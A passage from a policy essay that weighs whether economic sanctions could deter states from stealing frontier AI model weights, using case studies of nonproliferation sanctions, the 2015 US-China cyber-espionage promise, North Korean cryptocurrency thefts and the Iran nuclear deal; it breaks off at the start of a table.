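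The comparison slightly overstates how well threats work. Washington imposed sanctions only after a threat had failed, so the easiest successes are all credited to threats. A fairer measure counts all 195 threats in Drezner's tables, of which 90, or 46 per cent, brought significant concessions before any sanctions began, and another 25 did so afterwards. That is still a much higher success rate than Pape found.

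The disputes in Drezner's data are fairly small, though. Pape excludes disputes over trade and copyright from his definition of sanctions because they are weak evidence of whether economic pressure can achieve political goals. Drezner replies that higher stakes would make all sanctions fail more often, but would not change the finding that the successes come early. This seems right, but it means that the 46 per cent figure should not be applied to frontier models. On the other hand, every threat in Drezner's data was meant to make a government change an existing law or practice. A government threatened with sanctions for theft only has to refrain, which it can do without anyone noticing that it gave way.

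*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) describes a larger collection of 1,412 cases, including political disputes, and about half of the cases have nothing to do with trade. In 567 cases, governments threatened sanctions but never imposed them. If negotiated settlements count as successes and unknown outcomes as failures, there were 576 successes, 262 of them at the threat stage. The success rate was 46 per cent for cases that ended with a threat and 37 per cent for those in which governments imposed sanctions. Threats therefore still did better in the broader data, but by a much smaller margin than in Drezner's.

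*Using the Carrot as the Stick* reports, from research by Bapat and colleagues on the same data, that threats of severe costs work far better than threats of mild ones. Morgan and colleagues find that sanctions by several states succeeded in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for a single state, on their strict definition of success. Hufbauer is less impressed by large coalitions, whose members often weaken the sanctions in order to agree on them. States might avoid some of that by agreeing on the penalties in the treaty itself, before they know who the culprit and its friends will be.

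However, even this collection leaves out the kind of threat an AI agreement would contain. Morgan and colleagues note that the United States in a sense threatens every country with sanctions if it sponsors terrorists or tests a nuclear device, but they include such a threat only when it becomes explicit and relevant to a particular country. The data therefore omit cases in which a government reads the law and decides against doing either.

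### Nuclear programmes that never started

In 1976 and 1977 the US Congress passed laws that, with some exceptions, required cuts in American aid to countries that acquired certain equipment for making nuclear bomb fuel. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that these laws made the standing threat of sanctions believable, and that states which depended on the United States then no longer started nuclear weapons programmes. The states that went ahead anyway were insulated from American pressure, so sanctions against them mostly failed and the policy looked useless.

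Miller tests the argument with statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and detailed histories of South Korea and Taiwan. His 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, extends the work, and four specialists review it in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). Miller finds that sanctions stopped programmes already under way in only three of 22 cases, or 14 per cent. But nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since, according to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, compares this to a speeding fine, which has to be judged by the drivers who slow down as well as by the tickets issued.

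In Miller's theory, a threat of sanctions deters a state only if the threat is credible and the state depends heavily on the United States. He measures dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops. South Korea and Taiwan were heavily dependent, but they had started their nuclear weapons programmes before the new laws made the threat credible. In 1975 South Korea was arranging to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, the explosive material in many bombs, from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger loans for its power reactors and ultimately the alliance. South Korea cancelled the purchase early the next year. Hufbauer also credits the threat of sanctions alone with dissuading both countries.

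One objection is that other things changed in the same years. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, points to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries began to restrict exports of nuclear technology in the mid-1970s. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which was also restraining its allies. Coe also doubts Miller's claim that rewards work less well than penalties, because France and Pakistan expected to get the rewards whatever they did.

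These objections probably shrink the effect without removing it. New programmes declined mainly among countries that depended on the United States. A general shortage of equipment would not obviously produce that pattern, although these countries may also have relied more on Western suppliers. Miller's result also holds when he accounts for which states had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Despite his criticisms, Coe accepts that American sanctions have been effective.

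It is less clear how much of this applies to stolen models. A nuclear programme takes years and needs large buildings, so Washington could warn South Korea while the plant was still being planned. Members of an AI agreement might learn of a theft only after it was complete, when they would be asking the thief to give up what it had taken. Their situation would then resemble Miller's 22 cases, where the success rate was 14 per cent.

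Miller's dependent states also stood to lose more than trade. South Korea had a hostile neighbour to the north, so American troops mattered more to it than any loan. An AI agreement that threatened only commercial penalties would pose a weaker threat than the one Miller studied. Many of the states that depend most on the members would presumably have joined the agreement already, so a disproportionate number of the states outside it would be insulated ones.

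The threat of sanctions might deter states that buy stolen models more than states that steal them. Stealing a frontier model takes a first-rate intelligence service, but buying a stolen one from a criminal group takes only money and some chips. The possible culprits therefore also include rich trading countries with modest spy agencies, which are the kind of countries a trade penalty would deter. A credible threat against them would also lower the price thieves could charge.

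Deterrence depends on the state expecting better treatment if it doesn't steal. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, warned that the United States had repeatedly punished adversaries even after they took steps to limit their nuclear programmes, and that this made its threats less useful. An AI agreement that refuses chips to every outsider from the start, like the MIRI draft, has the same problem even if its members act in good faith, because outsiders are denied chips whether or not they steal.

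### The 2015 promise between the United States and China

The nearest precedent for deterring digital theft with sanctions is the US response to Chinese hacking of American companies. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published evidence that a unit of the Chinese army had stolen corporate secrets for years. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers, its first charges against employees of a foreign government over commercial hacking. On 1 April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the assets of people and companies involved in serious cyberattacks, including the theft of trade secrets.

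At the end of August, newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals under the new powers, weeks before China's president, Xi Jinping, was due in Washington. In mid-September, Obama told business leaders that the measures being prepared would show China that the United States was more than "mildly upset" (quoted in FireEye's *Redline Drawn*, 2016).

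On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced in the White House Rose Garden that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. Each stated the promise in his own words, according to the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). They also set up a regular dialogue on cybercrime. Obama did not impose the sanctions but kept them available, and he asked whether actions would follow the words, according to NDTV's *Obama Announces Understanding With China's Xi on Cyber Espionage*. The promise did not cover spying for military or political purposes.

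FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, published the first detailed study of what happened next. The company tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and counted 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. The number fell by 90 per cent over the last two years of that period, as Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported. Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the promise.

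But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so the promise cannot have caused most of it. The threat of punishment could still have contributed, because a threat can work long before an agreement is signed, and the decline began around the time of the charges against the five officers. SecurityWeek reports that FireEye saw an even sharper drop in the period before the presidents' meeting, when the sanctions order was in force and newspapers were reporting the threat. According to CyberCureME's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply since mid-2014, researchers say*, American officials had already said that the Chinese military scaled back commercial hacking after the charges.

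FireEye takes other explanations seriously. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under central control. He was also running a campaign against corruption, and officers using state equipment for private profit may have carried out some of the earlier break-ins. Public exposure made the old methods less useful. Laura Galante, FireEye's head of threat intelligence, told Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that it was hard to know whether intruders worked for the state or what they were after, and the magazine raised the possibility that China's hackers had become better at hiding. FireEye could also see only the networks its customers and products covered.

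The reforms and the threat may each have worked only because of the other. Sanctions put pressure on a country's leaders, who can respond only if they control the people doing the stealing. China's president had just taken charge of the army's hackers, so he was better able to respond to an American threat. FireEye credits the reforms, the exposure and the American measures together, and does not estimate how much of the fall each caused.

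The improvement did not last. In November 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese theft from company networks was continuing. A month later the Justice Department charged two hackers, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, over a campaign that had allegedly run from 2006 to 2018, including the years after the promise. By then the United States had imposed tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods, partly over technology theft, so China was already being punished. But the tariffs cannot explain why, if the charges are accurate, at least one important group had never stopped.

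So the threat probably helped reduce theft for a few years, without much harm to the United States. For trade secrets that would be a decent result. Its value for protecting model weights is less clear, because a state needs to succeed only once. Suppose, for illustration, that a country makes ten attempts a year to steal a laboratory's weights, each with a 20 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 89 per cent. If a threat cuts the attempts to one a year, the chance falls to 20 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the country would still have a 67 per cent chance of obtaining a copy within five years.

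### A short lead and slow sanctions

A state that wants a frontier model can also wait for a downloadable model to catch up. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A thief might get a somewhat longer lead by stealing an unreleased model.

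If members imposed sanctions after a theft and waited for the thief to give in, they would often still be bargaining when anyone could download the model. In Hufbauer's data, successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.5. Morgan and colleagues, who include minor trade disputes and cases where sanctions were only threatened, find a mean of 2.4 years, with about half the cases over within a year.

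Defenders of the threat can reply that it works before the theft, while the state is still deciding whether to steal. The model's short useful life then helps their case because it lowers V. A government that could get much the same model free in six months has little reason to risk years of lost trade by stealing one now.

The reply depends on the government caring about those years. Suppose the $40 billion loss in the invented example is spread over eight years, at $5 billion a year. With q at 0.21, a government that looks only one year ahead expects to lose about $1 billion, half of what the model is worth to it, so it steals the model. If it looks two years ahead, it expects to lose $2.1 billion, slightly more than the model is worth, so it doesn't. Leaders who are fighting a war, or expect to lose power soon, may well have the shorter horizon.

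Defenders can also point out that a short lead may do lasting harm. A state that is better at hacking for six months could plant hidden access in other countries' power grids and keep it long after everyone else has caught up. It might also use the model to design a weapon or to help build a successor that stays ahead. This gives members a good reason to prevent the theft, but it also gives the state a good reason to commit it, since the lasting advantage they fear is part of V. The two replies therefore work best for different states. A state that wants a better commercial model should be easy to deter and would do limited damage if it weren't, while one preparing for a conflict would be dangerous and much harder to deter.

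Free models catch up quickly because companies, many of them Chinese, keep training and releasing them. If China joined an AI agreement that halted such training, better free models might largely stop appearing, and a stolen frontier model could keep its lead for years. Sanctions would then have time to take effect. But a state could no longer wait for a comparable free model instead of stealing one, so the threat would have to outweigh a much larger V.

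Members would do better to threaten penalties that hurt at once. Hufbauer advises governments to impose sanctions at full strength from the start, because gradual pressure gives the target time to adjust and to rally its people. A freeze on central bank reserves can take effect within days, as it did against Russia in 2022. A ban on buying the thief's exports takes longer to hurt, especially if the thief can find other buyers.

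## North Korea and the case that nothing is left to threaten

North Korea probably keeps no large reserves in foreign banks, and the UN has already banned most of its exports. Penalties that would immediately hurt a trading country would barely affect North Korea, which makes it the best example for people who doubt that sanctions can protect frontier models.

Some argue that North Korea has already lost most of what sanctions can take away, and that its rulers shift the remaining hardship onto people who cannot object. A further penalty would add little to what the rulers themselves bear. On this view, North Korea will steal any model it can reach and use, whatever the members of an AI agreement threaten.

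### Marginal deterrence

The claim that a further penalty adds little concerns marginal deterrence, the deterrent effect of a further penalty on someone who already bears others. The American economist George Stigler (1970), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, used the idea to explain why governments do not punish every crime as harshly as they can. Harsher punishments often cost the government little, but they do not always deter more, because, as Stigler pointed out, offenders also choose between crimes. If the law executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, an attacker risks no further punishment by killing the victim, and a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars risks no more by taking five thousand.

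If governments have already imposed nearly every penalty available to them over North Korea's nuclear weapons, they have almost nothing to add over a stolen model. Sanctions may put enormous pressure on the country and still have almost no effect on its decision to acquire or use one.

One remedy is to punish lesser offences more lightly. *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) concludes that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal. For North Korea, this would mean easing some existing sanctions so that governments could threaten to reimpose them. That is hard to recommend because the extra income might pay for missiles.

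Stigler also expected governments to pursue serious offenders more tenaciously, which raises the chance of punishment even if the punishment cannot be made more severe. This deters a criminal who may never be caught. But North Korea is already under sanctions, so a greater chance of receiving the same sanctions adds no deterrence unless the members have penalties they have not yet imposed.

### What the UN has already taken

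The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme on 14 October 2006, five days after its first nuclear test. Resolution 1718 banned trade in heavy weapons and in goods for the nuclear and missile programmes, and sales of luxury goods to North Korea. Resolutions in 2009 and 2013 added cargo inspections and banking restrictions but did not restrict most ordinary trade.

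In 2016 the Council extended its sanctions to North Korea's wider economy. In March, Resolution 2270 restricted exports of coal and iron but exempted sales that supported people's livelihoods, and in November, Resolution 2321 capped coal exports. In August 2017, Resolution 2371 banned exports of coal, iron and seafood outright, and in September, Resolution 2375 added textiles. In December, Resolution 2397 limited imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year, banned sales of machinery and electrical equipment to North Korea, and told other governments to send North Korean workers home within two years.

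North Korea's recorded trade fell from about $6.5 billion in 2016 to $2.8 billion in 2018, according to KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency. Exports fell 86 per cent between 2017 and 2018, from $1.77 billion to $243 million, according to the agency's latest report, as cited in Sputnik's *China Accounted for 98.2% of North Korea's Trade Last Year* (2026, in Chinese).

North Korea continued its weapons programme under UN sanctions. It carried out five more nuclear tests, the last in September 2017, and that year first tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. It paused long-range tests during the diplomacy of 2018 and 2019 and resumed them in 2022, when it fired more ballistic missiles than in any earlier year. China and Russia vetoed new UN sanctions in May 2022, and a Russian veto in 2024 ended the UN panel that monitored the existing ones.

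Since then the economy has recovered without any formal relief. The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, estimates that the North's economy grew by more than 3 per cent in 2025 for the third year running, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). It is now probably larger than in 2017, before the UN sanctions took full effect. Sputnik's *Bank of Korea: North Korea's GDP Grew 3.5% in 2025* (2026, in Chinese) reports that the bank credits trade with China, arms production for Russia, money sent home by workers abroad and payments for the troops sent to fight for Russia. These estimates are rough. The Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016* notes that the country has published no regular national accounts since the 1960s, and that some specialists find the bank's figures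 too optimistic.

If the estimates are roughly right, North Korea has lost much of its lawful trade and replaced that income with money from sources that most members of an AI agreement would not control. It has more to lose than it did in 2018, but mainly in China and Russia.

There is fairly strong evidence that North Korea's rulers can pass hardship on to the population. A famine in the 1990s killed at least hundreds of thousands of people without changing the government's priorities. During the recent recovery, the price of rice has risen to more than five times its May 2024 level, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China*. Sanctions are probably not the main reason, since trade was growing, but the government has evidently been able to tolerate the increase.

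In early 2020 North Korea closed its own borders to keep out COVID-19. Its trade had been $3.24 billion in 2019, and Asia Business Daily's *North Korea's Economy Shrinks for Third Year* reports that it fell to $710 million in 2021. A government that gives up almost four-fifths of its trade to keep out a virus may not be frightened by a threat to take the same trade away. But it reopened the borders once it could, so it did not regard the loss as trivial.

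### Hacking under sanctions

On 13 September 2019 the US Treasury imposed blocking sanctions on three North Korean hacking groups, Lazarus, Bluenoroff and Andariel. It held them responsible for attacks on banks and companies, and cited estimates that they had probably stolen $571 million in cryptocurrency from five Asian exchanges between January 2017 and September 2018. All three belonged to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, an intelligence agency already under American sanctions, so the new measure added almost no penalty for the hackers. It was more useful as a warning to foreign banks, which risked losing access to the American financial system if they knowingly handled the groups' money.

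The thefts continued and grew. In February 2025, hackers took about $1.4 billion from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai. They first broke into a developer's computer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software, then altered the page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers. The staff thought they were signing a routine payment, but the signature gave the attackers control of the wallet. The FBI blamed North Korea within a week.

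The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, was more than four times as large, at about $6.3 billion. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* quotes an FBI alert that dates the theft to on or about 29 October 2026. The FBI attributed it to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also blames for the Bybit theft. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the thieves used about 12,000 digital wallets and moved money to a new one every 25 seconds. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes the stolen money to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and that the launderers then bear the risk of a freeze.

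Cryptocurrency companies froze about $2.7 billion of the Binance money, or 43 per cent. By 12 November the US Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of that (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*). On 23 November prosecutors started proceedings to recover more than $1 billion in USDC, a digital coin pegged to the dollar (Casiano, 2026, *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto*). Much less has gone back to the victim. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) describes $28 million, less than half of one per cent of the total, as the first major recovery.

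Even so, the freeze was a large improvement. Two months after the Bybit theft, Bybit's chief executive said that less than 4 per cent of the money was frozen. The $2.7 billion from Binance is nearly as much as North Korea's recorded annual trade, so freezing the stolen money may have cost the country more than any new sanction could. If Barnhart is right about the launderers, some of the loss fell on them instead, although the US Secret Service says that the freezing began within minutes. Nobody can freeze a stolen model in this way, because no issuer or exchange can block a copied file.

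Neither Washington nor Seoul appears to have announced new sanctions over the theft by early December. The day before the theft, the US Treasury had sanctioned ten people and one entity involved in placing North Korean IT workers in American companies (*Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*). Two Russians on the list allegedly laundered about $3.5 million each (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*).

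After the theft, the State Department mainly urged other governments to enforce existing sanctions (The Korea Times, *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats*, 2026). South Korea's foreign ministry was reviewing sanctions of its own. Its minister had proposed some on 1 October, before the theft, but the ministry responsible for relations with the North reportedly disagreed (Jung, *Policy rift emerges within Seoul over N. Korea sanctions*, 2026). President Donald Trump was noncommittal about blaming North Korea, which some observers took as an attempt to keep a summit possible (Bae, *North Korean Hacking Becomes a Variable in Talks With Washington*, 2026, in Korean).

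### Whether sanctions drove North Korea to steal

Critics sometimes go further and say that sanctions caused the thefts by closing off lawful ways to earn money. If so, harsher sanctions could make the theft of a model more likely. The table compares North Korea's recorded exports with the cryptocurrency its hackers stole, both in millions of dollars. The export figures are South Korean estimates, including the 2024 figure in The Kathmandu Post's *North Korea posts fastest growth in 8 years in 2024* (2025). The theft figures are estimates by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency and sometimes revises its totals.

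| Year | Recorded exports | Cryptocurrency stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,820 | 2 |
| 2017 | 1,772 | 29 |
| 2018 | 243 | 522 |
| 2019 | 278 | 271 |
| 2020 | 89 | 300 |
| 2021 | 82 | 429 |
| 2022 | 159 | 1,650 |
| 2023 | 325 | 661 |
| 2024 | 360 | 1,340 |
| 2025 | 469 | 2,020 |

Chainalysis puts the total from 2021 through 2026 at more than $13 billion, which leaves roughly $7 billion for 2026, most of it from Binance.

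The early rows fit the critics' claim well. In 2018, exports collapsed and thefts rose from $29 million to $522 million. But cryptocurrency had become much more valuable during 2017, so there was far more to steal. North Korean hackers had also turned to theft before the export bans. In February 2016, a month before the first broad restrictions on minerals, they tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and succeeded in taking $81 million. At the time, North Korea was still exporting freely by its own standards, though it had been under financial sanctions for years.

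The later rows fit the lost-income explanation less well. Exports were lowest in 2020 and 2021, when the need for money should have been greatest, yet the hackers stole much less than they did afterwards. Between 2021 and 2025, exports and thefts each grew about fivefold, while Russia was also paying for weapons and troops. Growing skill and larger targets seem to explain this period better than lost income does. China's commercial hacking before 2015 also weakens the explanation, since China had plenty of lawful trade.

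A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Sanctions may have led the government to build up its hacking units, which then kept stealing because it paid. They also removed one reason for restraint, since a country with little lawful trade has little of it to lose by robbing an exchange. Yearly theft totals can't settle either point, because nobody can observe how much a less isolated North Korea would have stolen. Whether or not sanctions contributed, the country now has experienced hackers who could try to steal a model's weights, and workers who know how to get hired by American technology companies under false names.

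### What North Korea could do with a stolen model

Outsiders know little about North Korea's own AI work. Hyuk Kim's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a 38 North study of published research, describes a national AI institute founded in 2013 and projects on topics including war-game simulation and nuclear reactor safety. State media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones that use AI. Nothing published suggests that the country could train a frontier model.

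North Korean operatives do use other people's models. The country's hackers have used AI to make fake videos of well-known cryptocurrency figures, according to Greig. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean IT workers were relying on its model Claude to pass job interviews and do the jobs, sometimes without being able to code or write professional English themselves. Anthropic closed the accounts, but a developer could not cut off access to a stolen copy that way.

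There is no reliable public estimate of North Korea's computing power. A South Korean state research institute reported in 2025 that North Korean scientists had used an Nvidia graphics card made for video games, which suggests that some equipment gets past sanctions but good equipment is scarce. Resolution 2397's ban on electrical equipment already covers AI chips.

Running a stolen model on a small scale would take few chips, however. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs about 35 Nvidia H100s just to hold its weights at one byte each. Forty would cost about $1.25 million at the 2025 price used in the MIRI draft, or 0.02 per cent of the Binance haul. They might draw 50 kilowatts. North Korea could probably smuggle in that many, or run the model through its workers in Russia or China. It would have far more trouble running thousands of copies or training a successor.

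A stolen model would therefore be worth most to North Korea for jobs that a few copies can do, most obviously hacking. If it doubled the country's cryptocurrency thefts from their 2025 level for one year, it would bring in another $2 billion before laundering fees. But it would have to be better at hacking than the models North Korea can download for free.

### Whether the remaining trade is enough

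People who think North Korea can still be deterred point first to the trade it has left. That trade came to $3.13 billion in 2025, including imports of fuel, plastics and cooking oils. Trade with China alone reached $299 million in September 2026, the second-highest monthly total of the year (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korea-China trade soared to $300M last month ahead of bridge opening*).

Whether that is enough depends on the condition V < q × L, in which the expected loss has to exceed the model's value. Suppose new penalties stopped all the trade in the 2025 figure, and a third of its value was a real loss because smuggling and domestic production replaced the rest. North Korea would lose $1.04 billion a year. Over ten years, with each year's loss counting for less the later it comes, at a discount rate of 10 per cent, the total is

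L = $1.04 billion × (1 − 1.1⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.1 ≈ $6.4 billion.

With the 21 per cent chance of punishment used for the hypothetical trading country, the expected loss is about $1.3 billion, which is too small to deter the theft of a model worth $2 billion. At a 50 per cent chance, the expected loss is $3.2 billion, which is enough to deter the theft. The break-even chance is about 31 per cent.

Only the trade figure comes from data. The one-third share, the ten years, the discount rate, both probabilities and the model's value are made up, and the answer is sensitive to several of them. If half the trade were a real loss instead of a third, a 21 per cent chance of punishment would be just enough. If only a tenth were a real loss, L would be $1.9 billion and even certain punishment would fall short.

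The border closure offers a crude check on the one-third share. Trade fell by about $2.5 billion between 2019 and 2021. Bank of Korea estimates reported in Asia Business Daily imply that the economy shrank by about 4.6 per cent over the same two years, which is very roughly $1.4 billion. That would make the real loss a little over half of the lost trade. The true share could easily be lower, because the pandemic did other damage and converting North Korean output into dollars is guesswork. Even so, one-third does not seem to overstate the threat by much.

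The model's value is harder to estimate. About $3.6 billion of the Binance money was not frozen. If one more theft of that size succeeded only because of a stolen model, and North Korea kept most of the proceeds, the gain could exceed the $3.2 billion expected loss even at a 50 per cent chance of punishment.

All of this assumes that China takes part. China accounted for 98.2 per cent of North Korea's recorded trade in 2025, and without it the members could stop only about $56 million a year. On the same assumptions, L would then be around $115 million, which would not deter the theft of a $2 billion model even if punishment were certain. A coalition without China would therefore have almost nothing left to threaten. An agreement like the MIRI draft, which China would help to lead, could threaten much more, provided China was actually willing to cut off its neighbour.

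### What Pyongyang asked for at Hanoi

Another reply is that North Korea's own negotiators showed how much sanctions hurt. In February 2019 Kim Jong Un met Donald Trump in Hanoi. According to Kim's foreign minister, North Korea offered to dismantle all its plutonium and uranium facilities at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, with American experts present. In return it asked the United States to lift the parts of five UN resolutions from 2016 and 2017 that harmed the civilian economy. The Americans considered these nearly all the sanctions that mattered, and wanted other nuclear sites included. The talks ended without an agreement.

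The offer is good evidence that the sanctions were depriving the rulers of something they cared about. They may care less now that Russia is a customer. In September 2025 Kim told the country's parliament that he would never give up nuclear weapons in exchange for an end to sanctions. That may have been a bargaining position, but he was certainly in a stronger position than he had been in Hanoi.

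Even taken at face value, the offer shows only that North Korea wanted relief from existing penalties, not that it feared new ones. But if a theft would spoil a real chance of relief, that lost chance belongs in L. Suppose relief would return exports to their 2017 level, an increase of $1.3 billion a year, and a third of that was a real gain. Over ten years, that gain would be worth about $2.7 billion. If the government thinks relief has an even chance, stealing a model puts another $1.3 billion at risk and lowers the break-even chance of punishment from 31 per cent to 26 per cent. If it gives relief one chance in ten, the break-even point barely changes.

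An older episode suggests that North Korea's rulers care about some kinds of money more than the totals imply. In September 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, and banks elsewhere began turning away North Korean customers. North Korea stayed away from nuclear talks for about a year over the freeze and carried out its first nuclear test during that time. Returning the money seems to have helped the diplomacy more than freezing it did, since North Korea got it back in June 2007 and shut down its Yongbyon reactor the following month.

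### Tighter enforcement as a threat

Members could also threaten to enforce existing sanctions. North Korea exported 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025 despite a total ban, according to a South Korean intelligence assessment reported in The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026). At an assumed price of $80 a ton, that coal would be worth $120 million, about a quarter of the country's recorded exports.

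A threat to enforce the ban after a theft implies tolerating the smuggling until then, but the State Department already tells every government to stop it. If they did, North Korea would be poorer but would again have less to lose by stealing a model. As long as they don't, its leaders have little reason to believe that governments would try harder to enforce the ban over a stolen model than they have over nuclear weapons.

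A better threat would be a sanction that governments have deliberately held back, such as cutting a large Chinese bank off from the dollar if it handles North Korean payments. That would probably frighten Beijing into pressuring Pyongyang. But the United States has avoided this step for years, largely because it would damage the US economy and relations with China, so North Korea has reason to doubt the threat.

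## Iran and the case for trading relief for limits

North Korea's negotiators at Hanoi wanted existing sanctions lifted. Some people conclude from this that if new penalties can hardly hurt a heavily sanctioned state, governments may get more from it by offering to remove old ones. The best example for this view is Iran, which agreed under severe sanctions in 2015 to strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief. It kept to the limits for more than three years and abandoned them after the United States took the relief away.

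### Pain, resolve and promises

In *The Art of Sanctions*, Richard Nephew argues that the outcome of sanctions depends on the pain they inflict and the target's resolve to carry on. Nephew spent 18 months as the sanctions expert on the American team that negotiated the Iran deal, according to a review in War on the Rocks. He advises governments to decide first on the least they would accept, then increase the pain where the target is vulnerable, watch how it responds, and tell it exactly what would end the sanctions. Past some point, more pain no longer weakens resolve and may strengthen it. At that point, a government should trade the sanctions for a concession, because waiting is unlikely to bring a better one.

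The political scientist David Baldwin pointed out in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971) that threats tend to burden a government more when they fail, because it then has to carry them out, while promises tend to burden it more when they succeed. A threat is therefore less of a burden when used against a trading country that will probably give way. Against a state that will probably defy the threat, a promise may be no more of a burden, and sanctions relief is a fairly easy promise to keep because both sides gain from the renewed trade. But by granting relief, the government gives up leverage and lets an adversary grow richer.

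Libya's decision in December 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes is probably the best-known success. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), credit both pressure and reward. The United States and Britain came to demand a change of policy rather than of government, and they matched relief to Libya's concessions, neither granting it too early nor withholding it too long. In 2011, however, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that the disarmament deal had been a trick to prepare for an invasion.

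### Iran's programme from 2010 to 2025

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, from the natural level of 0.7 per cent. Most power reactors use uranium at 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs use about 90 per cent. Iran enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges. The early stages take the most work, so enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes well over nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

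Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent in February 2010. That June the UN Security Council tightened its sanctions, and in July a new American law threatened foreign banks that dealt with blacklisted Iranian ones. At the end of 2011 Congress extended the threat to banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, with an exception for countries that significantly cut their purchases of Iranian oil. In March 2012 SWIFT, the network that carries messages between banks, disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks. In July the European Union's ban on Iranian oil took full effect.

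The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2017) reports that Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.1 million by mid-2013. The economy shrank by 9 per cent in the two years to March 2014, and more than $120 billion of Iran's reserves was stuck in foreign banks. Yet the nuclear programme grew from nearly 9,000 installed centrifuges in 2010 to nearly 20,000 before the deal.

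In secret talks in Oman in 2013, American officials signalled that Iran could keep some enrichment if it accepted tight limits. That June, Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on easing the sanctions. An interim deal followed in November. Iran stopped enriching to 20 per cent and diluted or converted the uranium it held at that level. In return, it recovered $4.2 billion of its frozen money in instalments. The Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action* also sets out the intended final bargain, in which Iran would keep a limited enrichment programme and the other side would lift all nuclear-related sanctions on an agreed schedule.

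The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action was concluded on 14 July 2015. For 15 years, it capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 per cent and its stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. Iran also agreed to cut its centrifuges to about 6,100, of which 5,060 would operate, according to the Swedish research institute SIPRI. In December 2015 it shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia. Sanctions relief began in January 2016, when the European Union ended its oil embargo and the United States stopped applying most of its secondary sanctions. Iran's oil exports recovered almost to their earlier level, and its economy grew by about 7 per cent that year.

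Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, monitored the limits. President Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018 and reimposed the American sanctions, which cut Iranian income per person by about 14 per cent over 2018 and 2019. Iran still kept to the limits for another year. It dropped its commitments step by step from May 2019 and abandoned the last of them in February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

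The table shows how Iran's programme changed. The last column gives its "breakout time", how long Iran would have needed to make enough material for one bomb. The first three breakout times come from the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021), and the last is a 2025 estimate by the US Defense Intelligence Agency.

| Period | Highest enrichment | Enriched uranium held | Breakout time |
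|---|---|---|---|
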